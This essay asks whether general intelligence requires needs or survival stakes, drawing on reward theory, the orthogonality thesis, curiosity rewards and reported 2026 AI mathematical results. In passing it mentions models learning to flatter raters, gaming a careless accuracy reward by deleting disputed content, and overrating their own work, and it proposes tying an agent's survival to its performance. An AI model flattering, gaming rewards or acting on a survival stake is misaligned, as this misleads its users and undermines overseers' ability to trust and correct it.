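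The reward is just a number in a multiplication, and the program can discard it immediately afterwards, though someone watching might say that the program had come to like the right button. As with AlphaZero's score, no shortage builds up between rewards, and if neither button gave a reward, the program would go on pressing both equally often. If the engineer moved the reward to the left button, the same formula would slowly reverse the habit. The formula works equally well whether the reward is points in a game or a fall in some bodily need, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

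A language-model agent can take its goal from a sentence, such as a request for the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday. The software puts the request at the start of the text that the model continues, and the model searches a timetable and picks a train. If the user had asked for the fastest train, the same model might have picked a different one, even with the same weights and search results.

The sentence has this effect because training has already given the model a disposition to follow instructions. Dispositions keep working after the rewards stop. AlphaZero needs no reward in a match after training, because its weights already favour the kinds of moves that led to wins. A disposition can also differ from what the designers intended. If the people rating a model's answers favour flattery, the model may learn to flatter them. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe a similar gap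 between evolution and animals in *Scalar reward is not enough*. Evolution favours reproductive success, but an animal's brain doesn't have to represent reproduction as a goal. The animal looks for food, water, company and sex, and has offspring as a result.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all our goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what has to be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or rejecting it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the hypothesis leaves no room for outcomes that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale. Someone might be unable to say whether a friendship is worth more or less than a career, but a reward function has to give each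 a number.

Some simple rules are also hard to express as rewards. One common type of reward depends only on the agent's present situation and action, and *Reward is not enough* (2022) mentions a study that found tasks this type cannot capture. For example, a robot might be allowed to set off in any direction as long as it never turns. The designer would have to reward north and south equally on every square, so a robot that kept turning round would score just as well as one that never turned. Giving the robot an appetite would not solve this, but letting it remember its last move does, because the reward can then depend on that move too.

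### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Changing the van program's goal didn't change its knowledge of the roads or its skill at planning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that intelligence and goals are separable in this way in general, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and argues that more or less any point on it represents a possible agent.

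Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His main argument is that a search for the best means can serve any end. An artificial mind could therefore have the only final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating the digits of pi for ever. He thinks simple goals like these would be easier to build in than human values. He would expect an intelligent alien to care about things like food, temperature and injury, because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them for their own sake.

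Bostrom argues that a mind could be intelligent enough to understand what is good without wanting it. This would be possible if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them, or a highly intelligent agent might never form those beliefs. A system might also search for plans very well without having anything that resembles human beliefs and desires.

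He separates intelligence from rationality for the same reason. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

The thesis needs some qualification, because a very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a system has a goal only if that goal is connected to its decisions. A mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also limits the thesis to what is logically possible, so Heylighen's objection about how language models acquire their values does not refute it. He adds that the thesis does not imply that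 it would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal.

Anyone who thinks general intelligence requires needs has to reject Bostrom's orthogonality thesis or restrict it to minds that already have needs. On their view, a brilliant sand-counter with no needs is impossible. Bostrom's argument does not prove them wrong, because he assumes an ability to search for plans and argues that it can serve any goal. They doubt that a machine without needs could have that ability at all, so an answer to them has to explain where the ability would come from.

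### Survival as one difficult goal among many

Ma and Narayanan compare five established definitions of intelligence and conclude that a system would meet all of them if it had motivation, could make predictions, understood cause and effect, and learned from experience. They then ask whether any of these four requirements depends on a body.

They think prediction requires the least. Language models predict human writing very well from statistical patterns, whether or not their words are tied to anything outside the text. To understand cause and effect, a system has to act and observe what changes, which a program can do by running some code and reading the error message. Motivation requires a way to tell better states from worse ones and a directive to move towards the better ones. Learning from experience also requires a way to tell better states from worse ones, plus a method for finding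 the better ones, which decades of work on reinforcement learning have supplied. On their account, all of these except prediction need grounding, but none needs a body.

Defenders of the biological view can point out that every intelligent agent studied so far is a living organism. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival made animals intelligent because it is a difficult, lifelong goal in a detailed, changing world that responds to what the animal does. A digital environment could have all those features. They expect that a sufficiently complex goal in such an environment, probably one combining several objectives, would also demand intelligence.

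Suppose a program has to keep an online encyclopedia accurate for fifty years. Its subjects change, its sources disappear and vandals invent new tricks, so the program would have to keep making predictions, testing them and learning from the results for as long as any animal does, though its mistakes would damage only the encyclopedia.

The example also shows an advantage of survival as a goal, which is that nobody has to define success. An animal that is wrong about what counts as food gets ill, whatever anyone thinks. In contrast, somebody has to decide what counts as an accurate encyclopedia, and a careless measure might reward the program for deleting every disputed sentence. Ma and Narayanan rightly require a reward to be grounded in real-world usefulness, but meeting that requirement could take most of the effort.

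They admit that their conclusion depends on their definitions. They count feeling, consciousness and the ability to create new goals as features of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general, and someone who includes any of these in the definition will reach a different answer. They also concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire a feel for the physical world, such as knowing how an object will fall, but they deny that every intelligent system needs this, since a system that operates entirely online doesn't handle physical objects.

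### Whether reward is enough

Sutton had suggested that rewards can express any goal. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, adds the hypothesis that maximising a reward in a rich environment would produce the abilities that make up intelligence, including perception, language, social skill and general intelligence.

"Reward Is Enough" compares a squirrel driven by hunger, a bodily need, with a kitchen robot given a score for cleanliness, and the two need much the same abilities. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. The robot has to tell clean plates from dirty ones, handle them, remember where they go and persuade children to make less mess.

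Silver and colleagues think that the choice of reward may hardly matter. They imagine an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent new ways of shaping stone and eventually set up a company. They go further than Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows for a highly intelligent pebble collector, by saying that collecting pebbles could make an agent highly intelligent.

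Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need. If the pebble collector begins in a city flat, it may try millions of actions without touching a round pebble, and until it does, every action earns the same reward, zero. AlphaZero had a much easier start because every finished game gave it a result to learn from. Silver and colleagues answer that an agent can also learn from other signals, such as whether it correctly predicted what it would see next. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the agent does not learn from reward alone.

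Vamplew and colleagues object to making the reward a single number. Suppose a kitchen robot can follow one of three routines, and its owners score each routine from 0 to 10 for cleanliness and for quiet.

| Routine | Cleanliness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub all day | 10 | 0 |
| Stay switched off | 0 | 10 |
| Clean gently in the afternoon | 4 | 4 |

The owners would probably choose the gentle routine. But a robot that maximises a weighted average of the two scores will never choose it, whatever the weights. With equal weights, the two extreme routines each score 5 and the gentle one scores 4, and with any other weights one of the extremes scores more than 5. A designer could solve this problem by rewarding the lower of the two scores, which is still a single number. That fix would not help if the owners changed their minds. A robot that has tracked cleanliness and quiet separately can adjust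 almost at once, while one that has received only a combined number has to learn again.

They add that animals have many drives, which work at different speeds. Pain calls for an immediate response, but hunger can wait for hours or days, so they doubt that a single signal could combine the two. They accept that a single reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation and acquiring knowledge. For the others, they propose giving the agent a list of numbers instead of one, though a list is no closer to hunger than a single number is.

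Other critics think that reward is the wrong basis for a theory of intelligence. *Reward is not enough* accepts that rewards have worked well in a limited class of applications, but argues that maximising reward does not explain how intelligent beings behave. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that defining intelligence as the ability to maximise rewards favours selfish and short-sighted behaviour. It adds that a fair comparison between people and machines would have to assume that they are all pursuing the reward on offer, because otherwise a clever pupil who does not care about marks, for example, would seem unintelligent. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) objects on more practical grounds that a reward for one task may teach an agent only what that task requires, leaving it without the general knowledge it would need as, for instance, a robot in an unpredictable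 place.

This last criticism is the most relevant to general intelligence, and Silver and colleagues can answer it only if the environment is rich enough. In a bare room with a tray of pebbles, the pebble reward would teach a robot only to pick up pebbles. Language models are good evidence that a system can become very capable without an appetite. But developers usually train them on human writing first and add rewards afterwards, so they are poor evidence that reward alone would have been enough.

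Investors are now funding more direct attempts. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Silver's London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a $5 billion valuation, to build superintelligence with reinforcement learning. Sutton started his own laboratory in July 2026. According to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), he wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

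### Whether it matters whose goal it is

Boden and Jaeger would say that a goal set by a reward belongs to whoever chose the reward. Bakshi lists the ability to form one's own goals as a possible requirement for general intelligence, but says that whether it is required is one of the most contested questions in the field.

To see whether ability depends on whether a goal is the machine's own, imagine two copies of the pebble collector before training. A cosmic ray flips a bit in one copy's memory, so that it gets points for square pebbles instead of round ones. No designer or user chose that goal. After training, this copy would probably be about as good at collecting square pebbles as the other was at collecting round ones. It would be odd to say that the accident had made it more intelligent, or that an engineer could make it less intelligent by approving the altered code.

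A defender of the biological view can fairly reply that square pebbles do not matter to this machine either. But that reply is about whether the machine has anything at stake, and no longer about where its goal came from.

A goal's content affects what a machine learns. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* proposes that two systems with identical experience will organise their knowledge differently if their basic directives differ. Two robots might see the same woodland, one looking for mushrooms and the other mapping the paths. Afterwards the mushroom robot would probably know more about rotting logs, and the other would be a better guide. If the paper is right, the choice of reward matters more than the pebble example suggests, but it would matter just as much if each robot had chosen its own task.

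It also matters how much the designer leaves open. If an engineer rewards a robot for each approved movement of its wrist, the robot will never find a better way to hold a plate. A reward for clean plates lets it look for one. Sutton wants to leave even more to the machine. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (Hu Hanyan, 2026), a Chinese report of a talk Sutton gave that July, describes his OaK design, short for "options and knowledge". The agent picks out features of its situation, sets itself the problem of bringing each one about, and learns a skill for doing so. It can then plan in large steps, using whole skills instead of single movements. The agent defines all these smaller problems itself, but it still learns from a reward. Sutton said that nobody can build the whole design yet, and that AGI might take another five, ten or even twenty years.

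### Curiosity as a reward for learning

An agent that sets its own smaller problems needs a way to decide which are worth pursuing. In people, curiosity often does this. Curiosity doesn't respond to a bodily shortage, so it is hard to explain for anyone who traces all motivation to the body. Bakshi says this kind of motivation "appears absent from current AI systems" and leaves open whether general intelligence requires it.

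*A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017) reviews three explanations of human curiosity. People may be drawn to whatever is new, to gaps in what they know, or to things they are getting better at predicting. The paper argues that each explanation works only in some environments. Seeking novelty, for example, works poorly where most new things are useless.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned the idea about getting better at predicting into a reward for machines. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, starts from the fact that anyone who finds a pattern in some data can describe the data more briefly. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, gives a short description of a huge number of falling objects. The learner keeps a record h of everything it has observed, along with a model that compresses the record. If C is the number of bits it takes to describe the record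 with a given model, the curiosity reward r is the number of bits that the latest improvement saves:

r = C(old model, h) − C(new model, h)

Both models have to describe the same record, because otherwise the learner could earn a reward just by moving on to simpler data.

Suppose a camera is pointing at a screen of 1,000 dots, each black or white. Listing the dots one by one takes 1,000 bits. If the screen shows the same row of ten dots repeated 100 times, the learner needs all 1,000 bits until it detects the repetition. Then it might need only 30, ten for the row and 20 for the instruction to repeat it, so it gets a reward of 970. After that, the same screen brings no more reward, so the learner has a reason to look elsewhere. A screen that is always black also soon stops bringing any reward.

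Random static is the important case because nobody can predict it. In 1990 Schmidhuber built a curious learner whose reward was the size of its prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a learner can improve wherever it makes large errors. A learner guessing 1,000 random dots will get about 500 wrong every time, so under the 1990 rule it would earn about 500 points a screen forever and have no reason to stop watching. In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the rule to reward improvement instead. Under the formula above, each screen of static takes 1,000 bits to describe before and after any amount of study, so the reward is zero.

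The learner could still try to cheat by memorising the static it had already seen, since reproducing those screens perfectly might look like progress. Schmidhuber's strictest measure prevents this by counting the model's length as part of the description, so every memorised dot still adds a bit to the total. The remaining difficulties are more practical. Testing two models on a long record takes time, and the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. The formula also does not distinguish important patterns from trivial ones, so a learner with an endless catalogue of wallpaper could keep earning rewards from it indefinitely.

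Experiments have shown that curiosity can teach agents useful behavior but can also distract them. In 2018 Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 games and other simulated environments, using only the agents' own prediction errors as a reward. In many of the games, the agents got better at playing even though scoring points earned them no reward. Many also learned to avoid dying, though survival itself wasn't rewarded, because death sent them back to the opening scene, which they could already predict. In another test, the researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel to a random picture at any time. The agent then took much longer to learn its way through the maze.

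Work on language models has started to use both kinds of curiosity reward. In 2025 Loris Gaven, Thomas Carta and colleagues built MAGELLAN, which lets a language-model agent predict how quickly it is improving at each of many goals. The agent then practises the goals with the highest predicted progress. MAGELLAN uses similarities in meaning between goals, so practice at one also informs the estimates for others like it. The agent never improves at an impossible goal, so it can learn to avoid it. Of the methods the researchers compared, only MAGELLAN let the agent master the whole set of goals as the set changed.

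Also in 2025, Runpeng Dai, Linfeng Song and colleagues added a curiosity bonus when training models on mathematics problems. Part of the bonus was larger when the model had assigned its own answer a lower probability, which encouraged unusual lines of reasoning. This is closer to Schmidhuber's 1990 rule. Used alone, it would favour gibberish, but the models also got a reward for correct answers. With the bonus, they scored about three points higher on a set of competition problems.

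These bonuses apply during training, so Bakshi could reply that a model in use still receives no reward for finding things out. But the model may keep a disposition to explore that it learned from the bonus. Whether or not that disposition counts as curiosity, it came from arithmetic on the model's own predictions.

### Exploring without being curious

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, argues that a machine may not need even a drive to be curious. He distinguishes curiosity as something people value for its own sake, as a drive that evolution gave them, and as a set of useful behaviours. A capable machine will probably need the behaviours, such as noticing when something surprises it and investigating until it finds an explanation. But it could do this because it has worked out that the explanation will help with its other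 goals.

Suppose the van program has been using a back road that takes 40 minutes, and a new road has just opened that takes either 30 or 60 minutes, with equal chances. On its last trip, the program should stay on the back road, since the new one would take 45 minutes on average. With three trips left, it should try the new road. The first trip takes 45 minutes on average, but after that the program can use the faster road, so each remaining trip takes 35 minutes on average. The total is 115 minutes, compared with 120 on the back road. The program therefore explores only when doing so saves time on average, even though its only goal is to keep the van's journeys short.

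A reader who commented on the essay takes this further. Kittens have to play because they cannot inherit an adult cat's skill at pouncing. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained cat's network and would need only a little practice to get used to its own legs. A fleet of robots could even explore without any of them being curious. Each could commit to a different theory and act on it until the robot succeeded or broke, and all of them could learn from the results.

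Another reader asks how a machine would learn to reason like this. A very intelligent mind can tell when something is worth investigating, but a mind in training can't do that yet, and a curiosity reward gives it something to learn from in the meantime. Schmidhuber builds curiosity in for a similar reason. He accepts that an ideal learner would discover on its own that exploring is useful, but this could take an enormous amount of computing, especially when other rewards are rare.

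Soares is probably right about the finished machine, and the second reader is probably right about how to build one. Even a very capable machine can't always calculate whether something is worth investigating. The van program could decide whether to try the new road only because it knew the possible journey times and their chances. Nobody in 1800 could have estimated how useful the study of prime numbers would be for sending credit card details over the internet. A machine that investigated only what it could show to be useful might not have studied primes, while one with a curiosity reward would have had a reason to study them for as long as it kept finding patterns.

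## What AI systems without bodies have discovered, and who chose the problems

In 2026, AI systems answered several questions that mathematicians and computer scientists had been unable to answer for decades. None of these systems had a body to keep alive, so their results test the claim that only a system with needs can make original discoveries.

### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

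The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the speed can grow without limit.

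In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The core speeds up as it shrinks, but the energy stays finite because so little fluid is moving fast. As a simplified example, if a ball of fluid halves in width and doubles in speed, its volume falls to an eighth and its speed squared quadruples. Its energy, which is proportional to volume times speed squared, therefore falls by half. The hard part was making several terms in the equations grow enormous but still cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

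OpenAI's researchers set the goal and steered the search. On September 1 they heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, and they put a new, unreleased model to work on all the open ones. They divided the model's agents into groups and gave them different versions of each problem. In versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, the task is to prove that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, while in C and D it is to prove that a fluid can break down under a suitable force. The researchers also set some easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

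The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the groups' most useful ideas for new prompts. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

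The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how OpenAI came by its method. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with extensive help from Claude and Codex. They were using an approach called forcing, which the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had devised. According to Scientific American, forcing exploits the term for an outside force, which most experts leave out of the equations. On August 15, Buckmaster and Alpöge used it to show that the Euler equations can blow up.

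Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about this progress and adopted the same method for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins and said that the company's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But Scientific American reports that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. In its announcement, the company said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the company also says that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

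The dispute affects how much of the idea came from the agents. If the agents got the method from Buckmaster and Alpöge, then people with careers and reputations supplied an important part of the discovery. But the pair had not yet published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and the agents, which had nothing to gain or lose, produced one in under four days.

Having nothing to lose may have helped. A mathematician can lose ten years trying to prove a false statement, but OpenAI could set agents to work on opposite answers at the same time. At least one of versions A and B is false, because Buckmaster and Alpöge proved in November that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Terence Tao described that proof, in which AI also did much of the work, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

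### Hundreds of results from single prompts

The results in OpenAI's next release are harder to credit to human guidance than the success of the Navier–Stokes agents, which had a lot of it. On October 6 the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The company says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

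TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to company figures cited in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. That comes to about 234 full solutions, or roughly six for every hundred problems posed. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how many hints the other prompts contained.

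The model also made mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics.

One of the results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. These zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. According to the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie on the line at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at each edge. The model proved that there are none above 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8. As a result, the number of primes up to x differs from the prediction by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^16 that is about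 10^14, where the full hypothesis would give about 10^8. A proof of the full hypothesis followed in November, also with the help of AI.

Another manuscript addresses a question that goes back to David Hilbert, which is whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by adding and multiplying has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had tried and failed to define the whole numbers within the fractions using a certain kind of formula, and the model's proof avoids that step. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model also disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December, by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

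### A faster algorithm and a broken signature scheme

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Suppose a cable between towns A and B costs 1, B and C costs 2, and A and C costs 3. The first two cables connect all three towns, so the third is unnecessary. A textbook method goes through the links from cheapest to most expensive and skips any link that would close a loop. But sorting the links by price takes longer than reading the list, and the gap widens as the network grows. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have had a method whose expected running time grows in proportion to the number of links, but it relies on random choices.

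In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Song achieved the same growth rate without random choices. They credit the main ideas to OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement in his November blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on the related problem of finding shortest routes, cites their result and acknowledges the same model's help with some of its proofs.

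HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, was a candidate US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher to break it, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength, according to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving 128 bits to 64 would reduce the work from about 2^128 steps to about 2^64. The model took 60 hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack.

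### Problems solved with nothing at stake

The 2026 results refute the strong form of the claim, that original discoveries are impossible without needs. These systems solved a famous open problem without a survival stake. Other people paid for their electricity, and a failed proof attempt did not damage them or bring them closer to being shut down.

The solutions seem original enough to count as discoveries. Leech and colleagues note that the manuscript on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain when others are struck out. But people make many of their discoveries by combining existing methods, and nobody had managed this combination before. The proof on Hilbert's question is more clearly original, because it got past an obstacle by taking a different route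 from the one specialists had been trying.

The weak form, that discovery is easier with needs, survives because nobody ran the same model with a survival stake for comparison.

### The people behind the questions

Defenders of the biological view can accept these results and answer that people chose the problems, defined success and cared about the answers. This is largely true of the 2026 cases. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the Navier–Stokes agents. Those mathematicians had a human motive for starting, because they had heard that rivals might be ahead and feared coming second.

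In the cryptography work, a person supplied ambition as well as the task. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, quotes a prompt that told Claude "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" suggests that the researcher had needed to ask for something harder before. A cryptographer who wanted to impress colleagues might not have needed the reminder. Still, the researcher seems to have raised the standard the model worked to with one sentence, without giving it a stake in the result.

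The defenders' reply also changes the claim from one about who can make discoveries to one about who can choose what to discover. Grigori Perelman proved the original Poincaré conjecture about a century after Henri Poincaré posed it, and his proof is still a discovery even though he didn't pose the problem. A defender would point out that Perelman chose to work on it. That choice explains why he spent years on the problem, but a company can keep a model working on a problem for as long as it is willing to pay.

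Choosing a famous problem also takes little insight, because anyone can look up the Clay Institute's list. It is much harder to tell which unknown problem would be worth years of work, or when an answer has taught people something. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* introduces a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI. Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort the problems by significance, and acknowledges that the collection favours problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes a test without that restriction. Experts set ten research problems, and it was hard to establish whether the proofs were correct without experts to read them.

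### Solving problems and understanding them

In September, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they regard solutions as a proxy for the real goal, understanding. If a computer had checked every line of a proof as long as the 199-page manuscript on the zeta function, but no mathematician could explain why the theorem was true, mathematicians could rely on the theorem but would have little idea what to do with it next.

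Other mathematicians share the concern. AGMAI, an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study that advises AI companies, says recent events raise urgent questions about the long-term prospects for deep human understanding of mathematics. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that people who understood the new ideas in all 372 cases could do many new things with them. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are happy to leave understanding to AI models too.

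According to the declaration, a solved problem can miss the purpose for which people wanted the solution. Spivak's hospital computer had the same defect, because it could satisfy its rule with a recording of a heartbeat. Giving a machine needs would not fix this defect, although the declaration may seem to support the defenders of needs. If understanding means that people understand, a machine with needs that grasped the whole 199-page proof would leave mathematicians just as puzzled as before.

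A system that explains its proofs well would help, and developers can test for that too. Two groups of mathematicians could read different explanations of the same proof, then try related problems that neither explanation mentions. The better explanation would be the one whose readers solved more problems, and a developer could use the number solved as a training reward.

People with the usual human needs also disagree about what research is for, so those needs evidently don't settle the question. After the October release, a group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson says this is as if G. H. Hardy had asked the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan who told him to prove all those strange identities. In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, Canonne (2026) asks theoretical computer scientists to decide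 whether their field exists to create knowledge for its own sake, spread it, train students, or solve problems for society and industry.

### How well models judge research

If models lack something that researchers have, it should show up when they have to judge research as well as carry it out. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

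The cause of these faults is unclear, as it is for the poor unsupervised work that Spivak complains about. The models might stop at a first attempt because they have no reputation to protect, or because training rewarded them for finishing. The study measured how well they worked but did not investigate why they fell short.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgement more directly in *TASTE* by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two scored at about chance, and one scored below it.

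The test has only 92 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little. Someone tossing a coin for each pair would score 60 per cent (about 55 pairs) or more about 4 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's low score could be bad luck, but the model, which came up with the main ideas of the spanning tree algorithm, showed no sign of being able to pick the better research proposal. Solving hard problems and recognising good ones seem to be separate skills, at least in this model.

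### Whether the models lack needs or practice

None of the models in *TASTE* had needs, so a lack of needs might explain why they all did badly, but it can't explain why some did better than others, if those differences are real. A lack of practice is at least as plausible an explanation, as it is for the case studies that Heylighen cites. A model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems in training and find out within minutes whether each answer was right, but it doesn't find out that quickly whether it chose a good research project.

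The way human researchers learn to choose problems gives some support to this explanation. New doctoral students have had needs since birth and often have careers at stake, yet their supervisors commonly suggest their first problems. Students get better at choosing as they see which projects work out. Someone who believes machines need stakes can reply that students learn from those experiences only because failure hurts. That may be true of people, but it doesn't show that a machine must be hurt to learn, since a machine can correct its errors without pain.

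Mathematics written in Lean would allow a faster experiment. Researchers could give an agent a library of checked proofs and reward it for proposing new lemmas, or intermediate results, that make the library shorter. For example, a lemma that takes 30 lines to prove but saves ten lines in each of 12 existing proofs shortens the library by 90 lines. The agent would have to decide what was worth proving, and it could learn the same day whether the library had become shorter.

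The researchers could first let the agent practise in some areas of mathematics and then test it in others. If its choices improved in the unfamiliar areas, it had lacked practice. To look for any effect of needs, they could then train pairs of identical agents with the same reward. One agent in each pair would receive computing power for the next round based on how many lines its lemmas saved, and both would be shut down permanently if it received none. The other would get the same amount as its partner, however useful its own lemmas were, an arrangement psychologists call a yoked control. Both agents would see their own scores and face the same shortages, but only the first could do anything about the shortages. If the first agent learned to choose better lemmas than its partner, its control over its own survival would be the likely reason.

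The Fields medallists could fairly object that the number of lines saved is another proxy, since a clumsy lemma might shorten many proofs without helping anyone understand the area. Mathematicians could therefore also read the lemmas, without knowing which agent had proposed them, and pick out those that improved their understanding. If the agent with something at stake shortened the library more but its lemmas were no more enlightening, its stake would have improved its performance on the assigned task but not its judgement.

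### Whether an AI system has asked a question of its own

None of the four main cases began with a question that an AI system chose unprompted. The work on HAWK perhaps comes nearest, because in the prompt that Willison quotes, a person asked for hard findings without naming the weakness to look for, and the model found where to attack. But the person had already decided to look for weaknesses in cryptography and had judged the easier findings inadequate.

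The models do choose smaller problems as they work. A person who asks for a proof doesn't list the lemmas it will need, so the model has to judge which ones are worth proving. The original problem helps with that judgement, because the model can consider whether a lemma would bring the proof closer, while a researcher choosing a new field of study has no such guide.

Models can also rank questions that people have already asked. Leech and colleagues report that the solved problems include 90 of the 500 that AI systems regard as the top open problems in mathematics. The ranking may be a good one, but models could have learned it from what mathematicians write about famous problems, so it is poor evidence that they could recognise an important question that nobody had discussed.

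Asking new questions is easy if they don't have to be interesting. In the 1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that proposed conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It compared numerical properties of the graphs in its memory and looked for inequalities that held for all of them. This could produce endless trivial conjectures, so a later version kept a new one only if it gave a tighter limit than any earlier conjecture for at least one stored graph.

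One of Graffiti's conjectures was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no two directly joined. In a row of four points, for example, the average distance is 10/6, or about 1.67, and the largest such set has two points. Graffiti had no needs and could not explain why anyone would care about the answer, but the mathematician Fan Chung thought the conjecture worth working on and proved it in 1988.

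## Self-preservation as a means to other goals

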